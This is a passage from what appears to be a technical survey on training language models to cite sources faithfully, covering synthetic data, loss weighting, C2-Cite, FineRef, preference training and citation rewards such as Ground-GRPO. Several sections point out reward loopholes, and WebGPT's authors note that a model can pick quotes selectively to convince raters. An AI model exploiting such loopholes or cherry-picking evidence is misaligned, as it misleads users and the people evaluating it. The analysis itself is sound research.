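Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write an entire dataset, including the sources. The models listed over 100 scientific topics, then wrote 25 questions on each topic and three relevant paragraphs for each question. Every prompt mixed up to three relevant paragraphs with three to six irrelevant ones, so the researchers knew in advance which sources an answer should not cite. They dropped answers that cited an irrelevant paragraph or wrongly cited nothing, which cut the dataset from 2,143 examples (SynSciQA) to 1,386 (SynSciQA+). They then kept only the answers in which two entailment models both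 classified every sentence as supported by its source, which left 669 (SynSciQA++). In a sample of 300 sentences from this last set, both annotators agreed that the source supported the sentence in 94% of cases and that it did not in 2%.

Synthetic paragraphs are easy to produce, but they are cleaner than real documents. On SynSciQA's test questions, 86.3% of GPT-4's sentences had a well-formed citation that supported them, compared with 28.0% on passages from climate reports. Models tuned on the strictest set matched or beat GPT-4 on the synthetic test, but on real company and climate reports they performed only as well as GPT-3.5.

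A strict filter discards data and can skew what remains. If each sentence has a 90% chance of passing, a five-sentence answer passes only 59% of the time, so an all-or-nothing filter favours short answers. *FaithLens* (2025), on training models to detect hallucinations, warns that filtering for correctness can keep too many easy examples. Even so, Schimanski and colleagues found that filtered data produced significantly better citations than the same amount of unfiltered data, while two or three times as much data of the same quality made no significant difference. FRONT did improve with more data, but over a larger range, from 2,000 to 8,000 examples.

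A model can also generate its own training data. In CaLF, a method from Aly and colleagues, a model starts with four human-written examples and generates many answers. An entailment model keeps those with good citations and enough of the expected facts, the first model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The process needs no stronger model, but took almost 14 hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for training on the four examples alone.

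The choice of filter also affects how reliable the scores are. When Aly and colleagues filtered with TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE uses for scoring, citation F1 reached 81.9%. With a filter that had done better on a test of entailment models, it reached only 77.7%. Part of the higher score probably reflects TRUE's mistakes, so the filter and the scoring model should be different.

### How much the loss weighs a citation

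Training minimises the instruction-tuning loss introduced earlier, here averaged over the $n$ tokens of the example answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}, \qquad \ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, P)$$

where $q$ is the question and $P$ the passages. Take a sentence of 30 tokens in which the citation marker takes up two, one for the opening bracket and one for the number with its closing bracket. The marker supplies two of the 30 loss terms, or 7%, and only one of those two concerns which source to cite.

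A token's loss term is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability. If the model gives the right number a probability of 0.25 and every other token 0.9, the number's term is 1.39 and the others are 0.11 each, so the number accounts for 31% of the loss. Once the number's probability also reaches 0.9, its share falls to 3%.

The training loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match the example answer, whether or not the example is correct. Giving citations more weight in the loss would not change this. If two passages support a sentence equally well and the example cites one of them, citing the other counts as an error. Whether a passage supports a sentence affects training only through the choice of examples.

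Aly and colleagues give citations more influence in training by multiplying each token's term in the loss by a weight between 0 and 1. Citation tokens get a weight of 1, and other tokens are weighted by how much they affect the entailment model's output, so a name gets more weight than "of". If the 28 other tokens in the sentence above averaged 0.3, the marker's share of the total weight would rise from 7% to 19%. On ASQA, filtered data raised MistralOrca's citation recall from 57.5% to 75.8%, and adding the weights raised it to 84.1%. Precision rose from 55.2% to 71.9% and then to 83.8%. Because the weights favour factual words as well as markers, the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the markers.

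FRONT instead adds more tokens that depend on the source by having the model copy supporting quotes, each with its document number, before it writes the answer. A round of DPO then trains the model to prefer ChatGPT's answers to a small model's. The table gives citation F1 for LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, the ALCE dataset whose answers are lists.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
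| None, examples in the prompt | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary tuning on the cited answers | 65.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% |
| Quotes first | 67.4% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Quotes first, then DPO | 73.6% | 56.9% | 24.8% |

Ordinary tuning brought the largest gain, but it started from a model with no instruction tuning. The chat version of the same model scored 53.7% on ASQA and 17.4% on ELI5 with examples in the prompt, so training on cited answers accounts for perhaps 12 points of the gain on ASQA and 24 on ELI5. The quotes helped less than DPO did. Human checkers found that 6% to 14% of the finished model's quotes, depending on the dataset, did not come from the document it named.

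### C2-Cite: markers that depend on the document

To an ordinary model, "[2]" is the same symbol in every prompt, whatever passage 2 contains. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, tie the marker to its document in four steps:

1. Each marker becomes a single token. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, is the average of the embeddings $e_j$ of the document's $N$ tokens: $c_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j e_j$.
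2. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether a word or a citation comes next.
3. For a citation, the model converts its current state into a vector $z$ and compares it with every document's average. The probabilities of the documents are $\mathrm{softmax}(Cz)$, where the rows of $C$ are the averages.
4. An extra loss makes later words attend to earlier markers, less so as the distance grows.

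The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

Choosing the source now has its own loss, but the target is still the number in the example, so training still treats a wrong citation in the data as correct. Averaging also discards word order, so "from 324 to 330 metres" and "from 330 to 324 metres" would produce the same marker.

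The researchers compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The plus signs after C2-Cite show which SynSciQA dataset it trained on.

| Method | ASQA F1 | ELI5 F1 | QAMPARI F1 | Average F1 | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 57.9% | 34.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| SynSciQA | 34.0% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| SynSciQA+ | 42.3% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 25.6% | 21.6% |
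| SynSciQA++ | 47.1% | 25.8% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 22.1% |
| FRONT | 72.0% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 50.3% | 20.7% |
| C2-Cite | 68.8% | 47.4% | 18.5% | 44.8% | 23.9% |
| C2-Cite+ | 72.0% | 48.2% | 19.5% | 46.6% | 23.9% |
| C2-Cite++ | 75.3% | 54.8% | 29.6% | 53.2% | 24.3% |

C2-Cite's abstract reports relative gains over FRONT of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in correctness, which are 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points. Its lead over ordinary tuning on the same data is much larger, at 20 points of F1 for SynSciQA++. Filtering the data added 13 points to ordinary tuning and 8 to C2-Cite. When the researchers replaced the document averages with ordinary embeddings, F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3% to 48.8%, close to the ordinary tuning result.

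Ordinary tuning on SynSciQA gave worse results than a plain prompt, even with the strictest filter. The examples may be a poor fit for ALCE because the SynSciQA instructions cover scientific topics and forbid citing two sources in one sentence. However, C2-Cite did well with them.

Better citations sometimes came with less correct answers. FRONT scored 15 points higher than the plain prompt on citations, but its answers were slightly less correct. On QAMPARI, moving from C2-Cite+ to C2-Cite++ raised citation F1 from 19.5% to 29.6% but lowered correctness from 15.6% to 13.8%. Tuning on SynSciQA++ also gave more correct answers when its citations were removed. Yu, Bai and colleagues suggest that citation markers disrupt the patterns a model learned in pre-training.

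Another possible reason is that a model trained to stay within its passages can say little that is useful when retrieval fails. On ELI5, human raters gave CaLF's answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.1 for ordinary tuning. Aly and colleagues attribute the lower score to poor retrieval, because CaLF kept to the passages even when they contained little useful information.

### FineRef: attempt, reflect, correct

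The methods so far train a model to get the citations right in one pass. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, train it to write an attempt, label each citation and then write a correction. For the Eiffel Tower question, an example could look like this:

```
Attempt: Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889 [1]. It is now 330 metres tall [1]. The World's Fair of 1889 drew about 32 million visitors [3].
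Reflection: Sentence 1: [1] is correct. Sentence 2: [1] is a mismatch. Sentence 3: [3] is irrelevant.
Correction: Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889 [1]. It is now 330 metres tall [2].
```

A mismatched citation does not support its sentence. An irrelevant one does, but the sentence has nothing to do with the question.

To build these examples, the researchers have the model write the attempt. An entailment model finds the mismatches, a ranking model finds the irrelevant citations, and GPT-4o writes the correction. The researchers keep an example only if the correction has a citation F1 of at least 0.8 and an answer score of at least 0.45, and beats the attempt on both. After one pass over this data, the model generates its own chains for three more passes. Chains that meet the same conditions join the training data, with labels from the entailment and ranking models replacing the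 model's own. The token loss covers the whole chain, so this stage also teaches the model to write flawed attempts.

The reinforcement learning stage that follows rewards each part separately:

- The reflection earns the share of labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. Two right out of three gives 1/3.
- The attempt earns +1 if its citation F1 is at least 0.7 and its answer score at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise.
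- The correction earns +1 or −1 in the same way, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.45.
- The correction earns another +1 if it is at least as good as the attempt on both measures, and −1 otherwise.

Training compares attempts with other attempts and corrections with other corrections, so a good correction does not reinforce the bad attempt before it. The last reward has a loophole, since a correction that just copies the attempt earns +1.

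The table shows the results for MistralOrca-7B. "Answers" is the share of expected answers or claims that the response contains.

| Method | ASQA answers | ASQA F1 | ELI5 answers | ELI5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023), prompted | 41.3% | 71.9% | 14.2% | 46.9% |
| Two examples in the prompt | 40.2% | 55.6% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| Tuning on four examples | 38.4% | 62.6% | 17.3% | 57.7% |
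| CaLF | 41.7% | 81.5% | 18.4% | 73.1% |
| FineRef | 43.1% | 84.9% | 21.4% | 76.3% |

With LLaMA-2-7B-chat, FineRef's citation F1 was 74.9% on ASQA and 68.4% on ELI5, again a few points above CaLF. The abstract reports a lead of "up to 18%" over GPT-4, which is a relative figure and equals 13 points on ASQA. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and was only prompted, so the result gives no evidence about current frontier models. With MistralOrca, FineRef leads CaLF by about 3 points, and CaLF's scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.2 points across three training runs.

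Much of FineRef's result comes from revision. On ASQA, its attempts had a citation F1 of 77.4% and its corrections 84.7%, while CaLF reached 81.5% in one pass. FineRef therefore has to write each answer twice to beat CaLF. Without the reinforcement learning stage, F1 fell from 85.2% to 80.6%, so imitating the chains alone did no better than CaLF. Removing the "irrelevant" label lowered the share of expected answers it included from 43.4% to 39.9%, which suggests that dropping off-topic material improves the answer as well as the citations.

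### What imitation controls

Example answers reliably teach a model to include citations, where to put them and how to format them. MistralOrca's score on ASQA rose from 5.7% to 55.6% with two examples in the prompt and no training, so most of the initial failure was probably due to citation form. Schimanski and colleagues count a sentence with a missing or badly formatted citation as unsupported, so better formatting alone would raise their support scores. They checked the well-formatted citations separately and found that support had improved too.

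Citation support drops when models are tested on unfamiliar material. FineRef scored 76.3% on ELI5 after training on ELI5, but 59.1% after training on ASQA. CaLF's score fell from 73.1% to 57.3% in the same comparison. Both lost less than 4 points when trained on ELI5 and tested on ASQA. ASQA's passages come from Wikipedia, while ELI5's come from the wider web, where search also works less well. Models trained on ASQA therefore face harder material on ELI5 and make errors that their training examples never covered.

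### Examples that contain unknown facts

An example answer may state facts that the model never learned in pre-training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tuned Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions without passages. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it under ten prompts, with 16 random samples from each. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it less accurate on facts it already knew. After tuning on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about facts it had known well if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned every example. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this loss.

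Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Accuracy on other known facts fell about 15 points from its peak when half the training facts were unknown to the model, but held steady when all of them were known. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy's predictions cut the drop to 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The cause appears to be interference between similar names. Training on facts about invented places with city-like names led to errors about real cities, while training on a million facts about entities named with random codes did almost no harm.

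Neither experiment involved citations, but references may be especially prone to this interference because they consist largely of names and titles. An example answer that cites an obscure paper from memory would also train the model to produce something that looks like a reference, whether or not it has learned a real one.

One remedy is to limit the examples to facts the model has already learned. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) selects whole examples that match the model's existing knowledge, and warns that the expert answers favoured by quality filters may contain much that is unfamiliar to the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, remove individual claims instead. They asked the untuned model five questions about each claim, twice each, and had another model rewrite the answer without the claims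 that the untuned model could not recall consistently.

When the tuned Qwen 3 4B model wrote biographies of 500 people, 56.2% of its claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary tuning. It also declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily tuned model had made things up. A milder filter, which drops claims to which the model assigns a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with 3 refusals and almost no loss of supported claims.

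Becker and colleagues don't count facts supplied in the prompt as facts the model has to know. By this definition, a cited answer fully supported by the passages in its prompt contains no unknown facts, so the entailment filter that removes bad citations also removes claims the stronger model added from memory. An example that cites sources from memory has no passages to check against, so its references would need a separate test of whether the model can recall them.

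## Preference training: what human and model judgements reward

Instruction tuning gives a model examples of answers to imitate. Preference training also gives it examples of answers to avoid, so it can teach the model that a particular citation is wrong. Whether it does depends on who compared the answers and what they looked at.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate two cited answers to the same question.
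2. Have a judge pick the better one. The judge may be a person or a model, and may see the full sources, short quotes or only the links.
3. Fit a reward model to many such choices, or train on the pairs directly with DPO.
4. If there is a reward model, use it to train the language model, or have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

A reward model learns scores whose difference predicts the judge's choice:

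$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

An answer whose reward is one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred. DPO replaces the reward with $\beta\,h(y)$, the scaled change in the answer's log-probability.

### DPO on a pair that differs only in its citation

Suppose the judge sees these two answers to the Eiffel Tower question:

```
Preferred: The tower is now 330 metres tall [2].
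Rejected:  The tower is now 330 metres tall [1].
```

The DPO loss given earlier is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big)$, where $h(y)$ compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens. Up to the citation number, the two answers have the same tokens in the same context, so those terms cancel. The closing bracket and full stop are almost certain either way, so they can be ignored. This leaves

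$$h(y^+) - h(y^-) \approx \log\frac{\pi_\theta(2)}{\pi_\theta(1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(1)}$$

where $\pi(2)$ is the probability of writing "2" at that point.

Suppose the starting model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.3. Before training, the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training swaps the two probabilities, the difference rises to 1.386, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. The whole training signal concerns the choice of source, whereas the citation marker supplied only 7% of the loss terms in the 30-token instruction-tuning example.

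The loss compares only the two citation numbers in the pair. If the probability of "1" fell to 0.1 and that of "2" to 0.2, the loss would again be 0.626, even though the right citation would be less likely than before training. The remaining probability could have moved to passage 3, which the pair does not mention. If the judge had picked the answer citing passage 1, training would have pushed the model just as strongly towards the wrong source.

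Most real preference pairs differ in much more than a citation. If the preferred answer also has an extra sentence, the tokens of that sentence don't cancel, and training makes them more likely whether or not they influenced the judge. Training can therefore make a wrong citation more likely if it appears in an answer that won for its clear prose.

### WebGPT and GopherCite: judging from quotes

Two early systems gave human judges quotes to make checking easier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, save extracts from pages and write an answer that cites them. In each of about 21,500 comparisons, a rater gave an overall preference between two answers with their extracts. Raters also judged how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well each claim was supported, but for most of the project these steps were optional 90% of the time. A claim counted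 as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, but a comparison still took about ten minutes.

Training used only the raters' overall preference, not their other ratings, and treated "much better" the same as "better". Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Whether claims were supported still influenced the reward, because unsupported claims were first on the list of things raters should weigh, but the reward model could learn this only from which answer raters preferred.

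People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures compare whole answers, so they do not measure what share of the claims had support. The researchers also removed all citations for the Reddit comparison.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with one verbatim quote from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning that the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer that needed any further information did not count as supported. Raters then chose between two answers, and a reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs.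 Like the raters, the reward model was given the quote but not the rest of the document.

The table gives the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible. The factual questions come from people's Google searches.

| Method | Factual questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Instruction tuning, best of 64 by reward | 80.0% | 57.9% |
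| Reinforcement learning, best of several by reward | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Human-written answers with their evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions. Each column covers only about 120 questions, so each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Even so, using the reward model to pick an answer clearly helped more than training against it, though it required writing up to 64 answers to each question. The reward model could also detect weak answers. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest rewards, its scores rose to over 90% and over 80%.

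Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer need not be true. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. This happens partly because there may be no text to quote for the true answer, since few pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

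WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's truthfulness partly to the search engine's filtering and partly to the instruction to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. But the systems also differ in base model and in how many searches they can make, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

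A model can also choose its quotes selectively. Nakano and colleagues note that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if other sources disagree. A rater who sees only the quote cannot detect this.

### Where people want citations

People also have preferences about which sentences should have a citation at all. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged for faults such as vague wording, bias or missing medical sources. They sorted the sentences into eight categories and paired sentences from different categories. For each pair, one of 402 participants chose the sentence that needed a citation more. Removing broken sentences left 2,596 pairs.

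People chose medical sentences over those from every other category, in 57% to 76% of pairs. Eleven language models judged the same pairs and agreed with people between 50.0% (chance) and 62.7% of the time. The next table shows how often people and some of the models chose each of three kinds of sentence.

| Judge | Flagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
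| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Most models chose the "citation needed" sentences much more often than people did. Ando and Harada suggest that this preference comes from Wikipedia pages in the models' training data. All eleven models chose sentences with numbers or names less often than people did, although the gap was small for GPT-5 on numbers and for Claude on both.

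The researchers then trained five open models with DPO on about half of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by a relative 5.76% on average, or roughly 3 percentage points. Three models improved by 9% to 12%, Mistral Small barely changed, and Llama 70B, which had agreed with people most often, got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree or how much the models could have improved.

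This experiment concerns when to cite. It doesn't test whether the source supports the claim, because the participants saw no sources and the models wrote no citations. A model could match these preferences perfectly and still cite the wrong passage for every sentence that contains a number.

### Judges who do not open the sources

Judges who see only that an answer has citations may reward it for having them. The best evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). For seven weeks, the researchers ran a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better answer. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. The votes record which answer people preferred, but not whether they had opened a source.

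To see which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the formula for predicting a choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of each model, $z$ is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ is the weight of that feature. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

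The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, and length had a larger weight of 0.334. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in citations on the normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The effect of citations was strongest for questions that asked for analysis and not significant for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. They downloaded over 20,000 pages and used a language model to label each claim-citation pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because there were too few to measure one.

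A reward model fitted to these votes would learn to score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones. Training against it would encourage the model to add links, including irrelevant ones, which are easier to find than supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that future work combine the votes with a separate measure of citation support, which would reduce this incentive.

The weights are correlations, so they don't prove that adding a citation wins votes. Answers with more citations may also be more thorough or accurate. The "irrelevant" label is also broad. It included some citations to related pages for claims that went slightly beyond the text, and a voter who opened such a page might still have found it useful. But the near-equal weights suggest that votes like these contain little information about whether citations support their claims.

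### Judges that read the sources

The obvious remedy is to have the judge compare each claim with the source text. Song and colleagues, who devised Trust-Score, did this automatically to build Trust-Align, a set of about 19,000 preference pairs. They combined about 10,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 with relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts. In some prompts, the documents resembled the right ones but did not contain the answer.

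For the preferred answers, GPT-4 combined the known correct facts with citations to the documents that contain them. If the documents had no answer, the preferred response was a refusal. For the rejected answers, the researchers did not insert errors by hand. They had a tuned LLaMA-2-7B answer all the prompts and found faults in 40,985 of its responses, many of which had more than one:

| Fault | Responses | Weight |
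|---|---|---|
| Misses expected facts | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Answers when it should refuse | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Adds redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Cites sources that do not support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |
| Refuses when it should answer | 8,786 | 0.50 |

The researchers multiplied each fault's severity by its weight, added up the results and kept the half of the responses with the highest totals, which were the worst. For the two citation faults, severity is how far citation recall or precision falls below 100%. Recall has a weight of 0.26 and precision 0.34, so an answer with all the right facts, 60% recall and 50% precision would score 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.5, or about 0.27. A wrongful refusal scores at least 0.50, so the final pairs probably contain relatively few answers whose only fault is a bad citation.

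Song and colleagues compared nine models after instruction tuning alone and after DPO. DPO gave the higher citation F1 in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 4.8 points on average across all 27. The two exceptions were the smallest Qwen models on ASQA. Four of the nine models illustrate the range, with the score after instruction tuning first and the score after DPO second:

| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
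|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 81.0% → 88.3% | 48.0% → 58.8% | 46.9% → 50.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 75.6% → 84.2% | 38.0% → 45.7% | 53.3% → 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.1% → 83.6% | 49.1% → 53.5% | 46.9% → 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 57.5% → 52.4% | 27.8% → 29.7% | 19.6% → 22.7% |

Some of the gain may come from answering fewer questions. On ASQA, where the documents contain an answer to 64% of the questions, LLaMA-3-8B answered 69% after instruction tuning and 56% after DPO. If it dropped the harder questions, its citations would look better. But LLaMA-3.2-3B answered more questions after DPO, up from 68% to 78%, and its citation F1 still rose by 9 points.

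It is also unclear how much the citation faults in the rejected answers contributed. When Song and colleagues left out the pairs aimed at these faults, LLaMA-2-7B's citation F1 on ASQA fell from 83.9% to 81.5%. Leaving out the pairs aimed at refusals or at missing facts lowered it by about as much. Removing every unanswerable question lowered it more, to 77.4%. Learning when to refuse therefore seems to improve citations, perhaps because a model that must always answer has to cite something.

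These results show that training on pairs checked against the source text can improve citation support, but not how much of the improvement comes from the checking. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would train the same model once on choices by judges who had read the sources and once on choices by judges who had not. GPT-4 also wrote the preferred answers, so *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) classes training on Trust-Align as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers. The paper's own method uses a program to reward citations instead.

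Song and colleagues also used the same citation measures to choose the rejected answers and to score the trained models. Part of the 4.8-point gain may therefore come from citations that the entailment model wrongly accepts, as with Gao and colleagues' selection by automatic recall. People would need to check a sample before relying on that figure.

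## Reinforcement learning with citation rewards

Reinforcement learning with a citation reward uses a program to score each answer individually, whereas preference training uses a judge to compare finished answers. The program can check every citation the model writes, so it can catch mistakes that no example or comparison covers. It usually needs an entailment model to judge whether a source supports a claim, and that model's errors carry into the reward.

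Designers must also decide how much to reward a supported citation relative to a correct answer, a valid format or a refusal. A poor choice can teach the model to answer every question, or to raise its score without improving its citations.

### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

WebGPT and GopherCite already used reinforcement learning for cited answers, but their reward models gave each answer a single overall score. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, introduced separate rewards for the facts, sentences and citations within an answer. They turned ALCE's measures of correctness, citation recall and citation precision into three rewards:

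- Each expected fact earns 0.2 if the answer contains it and loses 0.2 if not.
- Each sentence earns 0.2 if its citations fully support it and loses 0.2 if not.
- Each citation earns 0.2 if it counts towards precision and loses 0.2 if not.

If the expected facts are the year and the height, the five-sentence Eiffel Tower answer from the section on scoring gets a total of 0.2: +0.4 for including both facts, −0.2 for having two supported sentences out of five, and 0 for having two citations that count out of four. Deleting the three unsupported sentences would raise the total to 1.0, and also deleting the redundant citation would raise it to 1.2. The three unsupported sentences were true, so this reward favours leaving out even true statements that the passages don't cover.

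The researchers attached the reward for facts to the last token of the answer, the reward for a sentence to the last token of that sentence, and the reward for a citation to its closing bracket. In the sentence about the tower's height, the citation of passage 2 gets +0.2 and the redundant citation of passage 3 gets −0.2. They trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which can use token-level rewards, whereas standard GRPO gives the whole answer one score.

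Huang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then compared several ways of using the rewards. One of them, rejection sampling, is closer to instruction tuning. In this method, the model writes several versions of each sentence, the program keeps the best partial answers, and the model trains on the best finished answer.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
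|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 75.8% | 70.1% | 51.8% | 49.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 76.3% | 72.4% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Then rejection sampling, separate rewards | 76.7% | 74.4% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Then both, separate rewards | 77.8% | 76.3% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Separate rewards helped precision more than recall. Reinforcement learning alone brought modest gains, and most of the improvement on ELI5 came from rejection sampling.

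### Ground-GRPO: answer, citation and format

Ground-GRPO, which Sim and colleagues introduced in June 2025, uses a simpler reward with one total per answer. The output must contain four tags, which open and close the model's reasoning and its final answer. The first stage of training adds up four parts:

- **Tags:** 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once.
- **Format:** 1 if the whole layout is correct. If it is not, the answer keeps only its points for tags.
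- **Answer:** 0.5 for a statement that contains an expected answer, word for word.
- **Citation:** for such a statement, +0.5 if an entailment model finds that the cited passages support it, and −0.5 if not.

Suppose the question is how tall the Eiffel Tower is now, and the model writes four one-statement answers:

| Answer | Tags | Format | Answer | Citation | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
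| 330 metres, citing passage 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 330 metres, citing passage 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 324 metres, citing passage 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 330 metres, citing passage 2, one tag missing | 0.75 | 0 | – | – | 0.75 | −1.49 |

The mean reward is 1.94 and the population standard deviation is 0.80, which gives the advantages in the last column. A wrong citation cancels the credit for a correct answer, so the second answer scores no better than the third, which gives the wrong height.

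Format accounts for two of the three points that a perfect answer earns. The fourth answer is correct and correctly cited, but training discourages it most strongly because it lacks one tag. Its low score also pulls the average below 2, so training slightly reinforces the answers with the wrong citation and the wrong height. With all its tags, the fourth answer would also earn 3, and the advantages would be +1 for the two good answers and −1 for the two bad ones. Once the model reliably gets the format right, every answer earns the same format points, so they no longer affect training.

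A statement that contains no expected answer scores 0 whatever it cites. The model could therefore add a wrongly cited sentence about the tower's architect without lowering its score.

### Learning when to decline

The first stage uses only 300 questions, all answerable from the passages. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a refusal reward. If the passages lack the answer, the model earns up to 1 point for refusing and nothing beyond the format points for attempting an answer. If the passages contain the answer, the model earns nothing for refusing, while any attempt earns 0.5 points plus the answer and citation rewards.

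These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the passages contain the answer, and $c$ the answer and citation reward the model can expect if they do. Answering is worth $p(0.5 + c)$ on average and declining is worth $1 - p$, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{1}{1.5 + c}$$

For a one-statement answer that is correct and correctly cited, $c = 1$ and the threshold is 40%. If the citation is wrong, $c = 0$ and the threshold rises to 67%; without the penalty for wrong citations, $c$ would be 0.5 and the threshold 50%. The citation penalty therefore also discourages answering when the evidence is weak.

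In an experiment that fits this calculation, Sim and colleagues removed the penalty, and two Qwen3 models then answered almost every question. The 8-billion-parameter model's grounded refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0% to 22.8%, exactly the score of a model that never declines, since 295 of the 1,000 questions are answerable. The 4-billion-parameter model behaved differently, and its overall Trust-Score, which averages answer correctness, refusals and citations, rose slightly without the penalty, so the same reward weights may not suit every model.

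The full method also had mixed results. These three models answered without writing out their reasoning:

- Qwen3-8B improved. On ASQA, its citation F1 rose from 74.7% to 88.0% and its refusal score from 42.0% to 66.7%.
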